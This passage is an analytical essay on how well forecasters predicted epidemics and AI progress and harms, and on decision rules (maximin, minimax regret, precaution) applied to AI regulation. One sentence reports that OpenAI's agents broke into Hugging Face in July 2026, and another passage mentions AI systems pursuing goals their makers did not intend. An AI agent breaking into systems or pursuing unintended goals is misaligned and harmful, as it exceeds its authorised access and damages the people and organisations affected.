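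The CDC's warning may have brought some of the help that stopped the epidemic in Sierra Leone, where confirmed cases peaked in the last week of November. In Liberia they peaked in the first week of September, by the counts in *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*, so the outbreak there had begun to slow before the CDC published its warning. Modellers could not easily see this at the time. As late as November, *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) found that different models gave different answers for Liberia.

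Some early projections of Covid-19 deaths were too high and others too low. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London estimated that 2.2 million Americans would die if nobody did anything. The death toll eventually passed one million, as *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* notes, despite lockdowns and vaccines. The same month, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis worked through an example in which 1% of Americans caught the virus and about 10,000 died. In April a widely used model from the University of Washington projected about 60,000 deaths by early August, but about 155,000 people had died by then. The Imperial estimate was the closest of the three. Critics later blamed such models for causing panic. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* responds that the largest figures explicitly assumed no countermeasures, but acknowledges that modellers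 could have said plainly that this case would never occur in practice.

Short-range forecasts were easier to score, and most did poorly. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models on the CDC's list did no better than assuming case numbers would stay the same. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million forecasts made one to four weeks ahead. A 95% range should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but as the three large waves grew, the forecasters' ranges contained it less than half the time. Combining the models improved accuracy. The models' forecasts were worst when cases were changing fastest, which is when hospitals most needed them.

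### The argument between Ioannidis and Taleb

In 2020 the *International Journal of Forecasting* arranged a debate about this record. Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued that forecasting for Covid-19 had failed. Their reasons, which *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance* quotes in full, include poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting. New York State, for example, prepared for as many as 140,000 hospital patients at once, but the peak was under 19,000, though the state had locked down in the meantime. They also counted the 2009 British swine flu figure as a failed prediction.

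Taleb and colleagues replied that the forecasters and their critics were both wrong, because no one should ask for a single number when the distribution has a fat tail. They reasoned that modest uncertainty about an outbreak's growth rate produces enormous uncertainty about its final toll. Suppose infections multiply by eˢ over some period, where s is the growth rate times the length of the period. If s follows an exponential distribution with an average of 2, which is fairly tame, the chance of growth by more than a factor of x is x^(−1/2). An outbreak then grows more than a hundredfold one time in ten and more than ten-thousandfold one time in a hundred. Growth 100 times larger is only 10 times rarer, which is a power law like the one Cirillo and Taleb fitted to past epidemics.

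An average can be useless as a forecast even when it is finite. Taleb and colleagues give the example of a very spread-out lognormal distribution in which 85% of outcomes fall below the average. Someone who forecast that average perfectly would seem to have exaggerated 85% of the time. So if forecasters were estimating averages and the tail is fat, a long run of forecasts that turned out too high is weak evidence of bias.

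They also object to scoring forecasters on yes-or-no questions. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In a century with three pandemics, a forecaster who says 3% every year scores 0.0291, and one who says 0% every year scores 0.0300. The scores are almost the same, but the second forecaster would never prepare for a pandemic.

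Ioannidis and colleagues agreed with Taleb and colleagues that forecasts should cover a range of outcomes instead of one number, but the two sides disagreed about what to do when the data are bad. Ioannidis had warned in March 2020 that governments were making drastic decisions without reliable data. Taleb and colleagues answered that more uncertainty makes the need for precaution more obvious, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane. For risks that multiply and threaten a whole system, they want evidence that something is harmless before accepting it.

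Taleb and colleagues are persuasive about the first weeks of an epidemic, when waiting lets infections multiply and some measures are still cheap. But their analogy of leaving a plane before take-off fits closing an economy poorly, because the passenger loses very little and closing an economy costs a great deal. Ioannidis and colleagues made the fair point that anyone who considers extreme outcomes from the disease should also consider extreme outcomes from the response. Taleb and colleagues limit their rule to a narrow class of risks, so anyone applying it to AI must first show that AI belongs in that class.

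### The tournament of 2022

AI forecasts have a shorter record, but researchers have kept it more carefully. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, climate or disease, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record on short-term questions about world events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants made forecasts first alone and then in separate groups of specialists and superforecasters. The organisers then merged groups of each kind, and the members argued and forecast again.

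Superforecasters and AI specialists continued to disagree widely about the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among AI specialists.

Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

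Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so one surprise proves little. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, but these four were not independent, because they all resulted from the rapid improvement of language models.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. So the tournament does not support a general rule that forecasters underestimate new technology.

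Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The typical participant did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. This gives some support to typical-case defaults, but the rule will always do well on such questions until one of the events occurs, as will the forecaster who gave pandemics a 0% chance. The review also found no link between accuracy on these questions and views about long-term risk, so officials cannot use the short-term scores to choose between the 2% and 12% forecasts.

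### How fast the tests fell

AI has recently advanced faster than most forecasts predicted. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier in a set of very hard mathematics problems, was launched in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

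The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and the general public. In late 2025 the median expert thought that the best AI would solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In spring 2026 the median expert forecast that, by the end of the year, the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would be one that takes a skilled person 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

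People who expected fast progress made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter about AI. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on research engineering problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
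| Real software problems solved | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking contest problems solved | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks completed | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Even this group forecast hacking scores and revenue well below the actual results. Some respondents had expected developers to avoid reporting high hacking scores because doing so might bring more scrutiny. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high" that year, but the company did.

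Some well-known predictions have instead overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has settled five bold public claims and found only one correct, the one about an Olympiad gold medal. The incorrect claims include predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its count is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd, who also underestimated progress, thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

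### Forecasts of harm

Predicting what a model can do is easier than predicting what people will do with it. The difference is clearest in biology, where researchers asked about both.

In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the virologists in April 2025.

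The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. They put the annual risk in that world at 1.25%, or 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights closed and protected the models against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA screened customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). No one has tested that estimate, and it assumes that the safeguards work and that no equally capable model has open weights.

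In a laboratory trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to do the kind of work involved in rebuilding a virus. Half of them could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the AI models of mid-2025, some with their safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three main tasks, against 12% of those without it. The actual figures were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it. Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, predicting 40% for the group with AI.

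Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, but its results make 27% very unlikely. In the same field and year, forecasters had greatly underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in the lab.

The forecasters' broader estimates of risk hardly changed. They put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3% before the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. The earlier group of experts had said the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the virologists, which had already happened by the time of this survey. The participants and wording differed, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that officials should be wary of basing rules on such "if, then" forecasts, because people may say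 that a capability would multiply the risk by five and then, when it arrives, find reasons to think it matters less.

The predicted harm to elections was also larger than anything observers could measure. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI had made convincing fakes easy to produce. Dozens of countries held elections that year. In December Meta, which owns Facebook, said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around the main elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure, but Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University looked at 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. OpenAI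 had similar fears in 2019, when it delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model.

The evidence does not show that the election warnings were false. The survey ranked risks without giving probabilities, so no one can score it, and a small effect on voters is very hard to detect. Harm forecasts also have not always been too high. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the kind of event that many people had thought was years away.

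LEAP's latest forecasts of serious harm come from May and June 2026, and most of them will take years to check. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median expert's estimate by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Without either condition it was 0.3%, as *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports. (The panel's following survey asked about benefits. One forecast in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* is that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy.)

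### From poor forecasts to a default

If forecasters always miss in the same direction, shifting their estimates can correct the bias. For AI capabilities, that means assuming a new ability will arrive sooner than the median expert expects. An official who in 2024 scheduled rules on AI and virology for 2030 would have been five years late.

The same correction affects estimates of harm, because they depend on how fast AI improves. Suppose progress will be either slow or rapid, with a one-in-four chance of rapid. The panel's figures then give a risk of catastrophe by 2030 of about 0.31%, close to what the experts said. Raising the chance of rapid progress to one in two increases the risk to 0.54%, which is about three-quarters higher but still far from a worst case. This increase assumes no change in how dangerous a given level of AI would be.

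Forecasts of harm at a given level of capability have missed in both directions, as the epidemic forecasts did. The remedy is to widen the range around the estimate rather than move it up or down, and a wider range can change a decision. In the earlier example, a $50 million delay prevented a possible $10 billion loss, so it was worth its cost when the chance of that loss exceeded 0.5%. An official who trusts an estimate of 0.3% will release the product. But suppose the estimate could be ten times too high or ten times too low, so that 0.03%, 0.3% and 3% are equally likely. The average is then 1.1%, which is above 0.5%, so the delay is worthwhile.

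Taleb and colleagues are therefore right that uncertainty can strengthen the case for caution. When estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the high possibilities raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. But if the delay cost $200 million, it would be justified on average only if the chance of the loss exceeded 2%. An official who used the average of 1.1% would then allow release, whereas one who assumed the worst of the three values, 3%, would still order the delay. The second official would need a reason beyond the forecasters' poor record, such as the possibility of irreversible harm. The cost of the delay is also a forecast that could be wrong. The officials who ordered the 1976 vaccine, for example, did not foresee 400 cases of nerve disease.

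## Decision rules when probabilities are missing

An official who averages 0.03%, 0.3% and 3% assumes that the three figures are equally likely. If nobody can defend that assumption, the official can use rules that depend only on the sizes of the possible gains and losses. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, which can lead to opposite decisions on the same facts.

### Three options and two outcomes

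Suppose a company has built an AI system that will prove either benign or severely harmful. A regulator can allow open release, allow staged access with safeguards, or ban the system. The table gives invented net benefits in billions of dollars, compared with nobody using the system, so the ban scores zero either way.

| Option | Net benefit if benign | Net benefit if harmful | Regret if benign | Regret if harmful |
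|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | +100 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Staged access | +80 | −60 | 20 | 60 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

*Maximin* compares only the worst outcome of each option. These are −1,000, −60 and 0, so it picks the ban. It would still pick the ban if the worst outcome of staged access were a loss of one dollar.

*Minimax regret* picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice in hindsight. If the system is benign, open release would have been best, so staged access falls short by 20 and the ban by 100. If the system is harmful, the ban would have been best, so staged access falls short by 60 and open release by 1,000. Staged access is therefore chosen, because its maximum regret is 60, compared with 100 for the ban and 1,000 for open release.

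Unlike maximin, minimax regret accounts for what a ban gives up, but its result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose staged access would lose 90 instead of 60 if the system were harmful. Its largest regret would then be 90, still below the ban's 100, so the rule would select staged access. If the regulator then removed open release from the list, the best possible result with a benign system would drop to 80. The ban's largest regret would fall below 90, and the rule would select the ban instead. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding an extravagant option to the list.

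### The break-even probability

Expected value needs a probability of harm, p. The three options are then worth:

- Open release: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
- Staged access: 80(1 − p) − 60p = 80 − 140p
- Ban: 0

Open release is better than staged access when 100 − 1,100p is greater than 80 − 140p, which means p is below 20/960, or about 2.1%. Staged access is better than the ban when 140p is less than 80, which means p is below about 57%. Above that, the ban is best.

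Each of these thresholds is a *break-even probability*, the probability of harm at which a precaution's expected gain equals its expected loss. If a precaution gives up c when the system is benign and saves b when it is harmful, the break-even probability is c/(c + b). Choosing staged access over open release gives up 20 and saves 940, so its break-even probability is 20/(20 + 940), or about 2.1%. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) applies the same formula to a doctor's choice between watching a patient and treating aggressively.

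The regulator only has to judge whether the probability of harm is above or below 2.1%, so an estimate as vague as "between 5% and 40%" is enough to choose staged access. Sometimes even a rough estimate of probability is unnecessary. Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth having because even the lowest benefit in that range exceeds the cost.

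A range from 0.1% to 20% rules out the ban but doesn't settle the choice between the other two options. For two options, minimax regret means comparing the midpoint of the range with the break-even probability. The midpoint is about 10%, well above the break-even probability of 2.1%, so the regulator should choose staged access.

A range also changes which option a regulator would choose under maximin, if the regulator applies the rule to expected values. At 20%, the worst end of the range, staged access is worth +52, open release −120 and the ban 0, so the regulator would choose staged access. A regulator who is sure only that severe harm is less likely than not would make the same choice, because staged access is still worth +10 at 50%. Maximin leads to a ban in this example only when the regulator cannot rule out probabilities above 57%.

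### Weak and strong precaution

Governments that want to act before the evidence is complete usually cite the *precautionary principle*, which has more than twenty definitions. The best-known weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

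Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, also identifies a "super-strong" version, which would stop an activity until there is scientific proof that the damage will not occur, a higher standard of proof than a criminal court requires. Some industry groups promote an opposing "innovation principle" for AI, under which speculative harms should not hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because each requires officials to consider the harm from both false alarms and missed hazards.

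Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the weak version of the principle a truism, but a useful one against companies that demand certainty before they are regulated. It stops the regulator in the example from choosing open release merely because nobody has proved the system dangerous. It does not help the regulator choose between staged access and a ban.

His main objection is that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that rejects nuclear power because of possible accidents may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Similarly, the AI system's developer cannot prove that release is harmless, but the regulator cannot prove that a ban is harmless either, since the system might have helped find a treatment that saves lives.

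Sunstein argues that people overlook this because losses bother them more than missed gains do, and because they tend to think of nature as benign and new technology as dangerous. They also focus on risks that come easily to mind, and neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation.

The objection defeats any principle that treats all possible harms alike. It is weaker when one option's worst outcome is far worse than any outcome of the others. Gardiner proposed a principle limited to such cases, which would not forbid everything.

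### Gardiner's narrower principle

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner adapted conditions that the philosopher John Rawls had set for using maximin in a theory of justice. Officials should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when four things are true:

1. They have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little for what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
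3. The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. The threats are credible, so that far-fetched disasters do not count.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, the extra $50 is a poor reason to risk being shot. Gardiner thinks climate change also meets the conditions, because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions.

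The second condition does most of the work. In the AI example, staged access could bring in $80 billion more than the ban, and a regulator who cares about that money cannot use Gardiner's principle to justify banning the system. The principle is therefore much less restrictive than maximin. (A reply, *There is no core to precaution* (2009), argues that precautionary practices in navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that it makes little sense to rank such principles from weak to strong.)

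### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin when probabilities are missing, and finds each more forceful than the one before. The first is that the argument for maximin is trivial. People should obviously pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, but real precautions are expensive. Sunstein largely accepts this objection. Following maximin on climate change would require enormous immediate spending, raise energy prices, and probably increase poverty. The interesting question is whether maximin still makes sense when it is expensive, and Gardiner's second condition leaves that question unanswered.

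The second objection, which economists raised against Rawls, is that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin, because anyone else would accept a slightly worse minimum for a large enough gain. Sunstein replies that this assumes the chooser knows the probabilities. It would be absurd to refuse a one-in-a-million risk whatever the reward, but a person who knows nothing about the odds is not doing that. He concedes that the objection works when people can at least tell that the probability of the bad outcome is below some low limit.

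The third objection, from Friedman, is that people's choices always reveal a probability. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still have no idea what the real odds are. The political theorist Jon Elster similarly argued that a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number.

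Phillips-Robins replies to Elster that guesses about probability may reflect psychological biases, but so may intuitions about when to be cautious, and that officials can improve an estimate as they learn. Both points are true, but they do not show that the first estimate is good enough to rely on. Friedman's argument is more useful as a check on a decision already made. In the example, a regulator who bans the system acts as if severe harm were more than 57% likely, and should be willing to defend that figure or explain what else justifies the ban.

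The last objection, and the strongest in Sunstein's view, is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give some range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%. Sunstein agrees but says that exotic cases do arise, including some we face now. The objection is more damaging than this reply suggests, because a probability ceiling of 50% was enough to change the maximin choice in the AI example from a ban to staged access.

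Phillips-Robins adds that, in practice, maximin gives no guidance when every option leaves some chance of the worst outcome, as every pandemic policy does. In his view, limiting the rule to plausible threats doesn't help much, because officials need probabilities to set the limit sensibly. For example, they might tolerate a 0.01% risk of a reactor accident but not a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory. But officials don't need such precise probabilities if they set a very low limit, as British emergency planners did.

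Phillips-Robins prefers cost-benefit analysis supported by qualitative argument, because tiny probabilities of vast losses can dominate the calculation. Some physicists once raised the possibility that a particle accelerator could create matter that would destroy the Earth. The judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then be an expected loss of at least $600 million, and anyone could block a project by imagining a terrible enough outcome. Phillips-Robins suggests that the more extreme a claimed effect is, the less officials should trust the estimate behind it.

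### When maximin is worth following

Sunstein finds maximin attractive when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and the regulator does not lose too much by being cautious. Suppose that allowing a technology could bring $2 billion a year or cost $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but few people would give up $2 billion to avoid losing $10 million, even if they had no idea of the odds.

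These conditions give a clear answer in the AI example if the regulator compares the options in pairs. Moving from open release to staged access gives up 20 of the possible gain and improves the worst case by 940. Moving from staged access to a ban gives up another 80 and improves the worst case by only 60. Sunstein's test supports the first move but gives little support to the second, so it favors staged access, as minimax regret does.

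The test also addresses a problem with maximin when there are many dangers. A society facing a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything it has on the first few and have nothing left for ordinary hazards that are 90% likely to occur. In *Maximin*, Sunstein concludes that maximin is generally a bad rule for regulators because it tends to reduce well-being. He makes exceptions for cases where probabilities are missing, where risks have fat tails, or where cost-benefit analysis would also support preventing a very bad outcome.

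### The dismal theorem

Fat tails can undermine an expected-value calculation even when analysts have probabilities. In February 2009, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman published what he called the *dismal theorem* about climate change. Under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, which implies that society should give up nearly all its income to prevent it.

The theorem combines a fat tail with the common assumption that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer one is. Let c be people's consumption as a share of today's, and suppose their welfare is −1/c. Welfare is then −10 if consumption falls to a tenth and −100 if it falls to a hundredth. A 1 in 1,000 chance of the first fall adds 0.01 to the expected loss. If each further tenfold fall is ten times rarer than the one before, each adds another 0.01, and the total grows without limit. If each is a hundred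 times rarer, they add 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, and the total stays near 0.011.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus stated the condition in general form. If risk aversion is α (above 1), welfare is proportional to −c^(1−α), where c is consumption. If the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to c^k, each level of consumption contributes an amount proportional to c^(k+1−α) to the expected loss, and the sum is finite only if α is less than k + 2. A fat tail therefore makes the expected loss infinite only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk.

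Weitzman expected very fat tails because analysts must estimate a distribution's spread from limited data. They have to allow for the spread being wider than it looks, which fattens the tail they should use even if the true distribution has a thin one. The effect is greater when there is less data, so his argument also applies to new risks other than climate change.

*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) develops the criticism. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of its hitting us, which nobody believes. Any firm upper limit on warming also removes the infinity, and Nordhaus thought ice-core records provided one, at around 12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

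He also examined economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of the cases, but the frequency of larger falls dropped so quickly with size that the theorem would hold only with unusually high risk aversion. This evidence is helpful but limited, because a ruined country can trade with other countries and receive aid from them, which would not be possible in a worldwide collapse, and because the record contains no disaster worse than those people have already lived through.

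Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied to the earlier paper that he cared more about the basic idea than its mathematical form. Under the usual economic models, the recommended policy let greenhouse gases rise to about two and a half times their highest level in 800,000 years, and uncertainty about extremes barely affected it. He found this implausible. Modelers had taken a formula for the damage from slight warming and extended it to extreme warming, where other formulas that fit the known data equally well gave far higher damage. Capping the possible loss makes the expected loss finite, but its size then depends on where the analyst puts the cap.

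The AI example has such a cap, because its worst outcome is a loss of $1,000 billion. If open release could cause a loss of $10,000 billion, the break-even probability for staged access would fall from 2.1% to 0.2%, and at $100,000 billion to 0.02%. The choice between staged access and the ban would not change as long as the safeguards still limited the loss to $60 billion. This supports another of Nordhaus's criticisms, that the theorem contains no policies. A regulator needs to know both how fat the tail is and how much of it a precaution would remove.

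### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Some decision rules let a regulator give the worst case special attention without ignoring everything else. The legal scholar Daniel Farber proposed one that he calls the α-precautionary principle, where α measures pessimism and is unrelated to Nordhaus's α. *Uncertainty* (Farber 2012) has officials identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then decide how pessimistic to be in balancing the two. They score each option as α times its worst outcome plus (1 − α) times its best. An α of 1 gives maximin, and an α of 0 counts only the best case.

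Farber applied the rule to climate change with an α of only 0.01. He took the best case to be a benefit of $1 trillion and the worst to be the collapse of the world economy, which he wrote as a loss of $10^16. With these figures, the cost of doing nothing is about $99 trillion. (Farber gives $9 trillion because he converts $10^16 to $1,000 trillion instead of $10,000 trillion, but correcting the error strengthens his conclusion.) Under this rule, even an optimist should pay a great deal to cut emissions.

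Farber was less cautious about nanotechnology, which makes materials from extremely small particles. Some of these particles damage the lungs of mice, but others might lead to new cancer treatments or cheap clean water. Because the best case was so good, he opposed stopping development and instead recommended safety research and limits on public exposure.

This method has the advantage of making politicians state openly how pessimistic they are. The White House budget office could publish standard values of α and ask agencies to explain when they depart from them. But with only two outcomes, α takes exactly the same place in the formula as the probability of harm. In the AI example, the method leads to open release if α is below 2.1%, staged access if it is between 2.1% and 57%, and the ban if it is higher. An official who cannot say whether the probability is 1% or 3% may find it just as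 hard to choose between an α of 0.01 and one of 0.03.

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the probabilities but lets people give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Under the rule in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019), a cautious person might weight the better of two outcomes by the square of its probability, so that a 90% chance counts as 81%, and give the remaining weight to the worse one. In the AI example, this lowers the threshold for staged access from 2.1% to about 1% and for a ban from 57% to about 35%, which is a real difference but still far from maximin.

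Buchak also argues that a government should be cautious on other people's behalf. Reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, so someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitudes should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of caution is a better basis for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities. If so, officials don't have to show that probabilities are missing before giving bad outcomes extra weight.

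### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All these rules assume that the regulator has a complete list of outcomes. Dominitz and Manski relax this assumption. They give each outcome a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, which expresses how seriously to take it, whereas standard decision theory treats an outcome as either possible or impossible. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to 1, so a regulator can raise one without lowering the others. The regulator can also give a weight to "none of the above".

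A regulator can use weights with minimax regret by multiplying each regret by the weight of its outcome. If the benign outcome in the AI example has a weight of 1, open release is the best choice when the harmful outcome has a weight below 0.02, and staged access is best when that weight is above 0.02.

Under maximin, reducing the weight on harm does not change the result as long as the weight stays above zero. Open release and staged access still have negative worst scores, so the ban wins. If the weight is zero, every option has a worst score of zero and maximin does not rank them, even though open release is then obviously best.

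To account for "none of the above", the regulator has to assume a limit on how much better or worse one option could be than another if something unforeseen happened. Suppose an unlisted outcome could make staged access up to $600 billion worse than the ban, and no option would do better than the ban in that case. If the regulator gives this outcome a weight of 0.1, the weighted regret of staged access is $60 billion, and staged access remains the best choice. At a weight of 0.2, the weighted regret rises to $120 billion, more than the ban's $100 billion, so the regulator should ban the system. The precautionary principle is therefore a special case of the theory, in which surprises are mostly unpleasant and one option is more exposed to them.

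The theory shows what a regulator must believe for unknown dangers to justify a ban, but it can't show whether the right weight is 0.1 or 0.2. It also doesn't show how to put a limit on the harm from something nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski intend to study whether real decision makers find the weights useful.

### The maximin argument for regulating AI

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) uses maximin to argue for regulating AI. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, was responding to an argument in the newsletter AI Snake Oil that estimates of extinction risk from AI were too unreliable to guide policy. He points out that governments already act on risks they cannot measure precisely, such as climate change and pandemics. When a new technology creates a meaningful but uncertain risk of catastrophe, he argues, governments should choose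 the policy with the best worst-case outcome. For AI, that means substantial regulation now instead of waiting. He called SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, a small step in the right direction.

Tokson also argues that people can roughly estimate the risk by looking at how often AI already outperforms humans at particular tasks, how often AI systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, and how often more capable species have wiped out others. They can then multiply the probabilities of the separate steps to get an overall estimate. He cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more.

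If that estimate is good, maximin is not needed to justify precautions. At 10%, staged access in the example has an expected value of +66, compared with −10 for open release and 0 for the ban, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favours precautions. If the estimate is poor, it can still help meet Gardiner's fourth condition by showing that the threat is credible. But forecasters disagree widely, with medians of 12% and 2% in the 2022 tournament. Those figures cover all AI over many decades, so the chance for any single system should be much lower.

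Maximin also recommends stricter regulation than Tokson proposes. He asks for basic safety requirements, which resemble staged access. Staged access still has a worst case of −60, so maximin favours a ban instead. Tokson's argument works well if open release is the only alternative to regulation, since staged access then gives up 20 to avoid a further loss of 940. If a ban is also an option, he needs a reason to stop at safety requirements. The obvious reason is that a ban would give up too much, but maximin cannot take that into account.

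A ban may also fail to prevent the harm. Suppose developers abroad release a similar system anyway, and a country with a ban loses $70 billion because its defenders lack access to such tools. The ban's worst case is then −70, compared with −60 for staged access, so staged access becomes the maximin choice.

### What precaution gives up

Gardiner's version of maximin applies to AI only if society would lose little by being cautious. Tokson does not claim that it would, and he concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers judged that the benefits it impeded outweighed the harms. How much society loses depends on the precaution. The short delay to GPT-5.6 probably did little harm compared with a serious cyberattack, but society would lose more from a permanent ban on more capable models. Sunstein thinks that removing every worst case associated with AI would also sacrifice extraordinary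 gains in money, health and safety.

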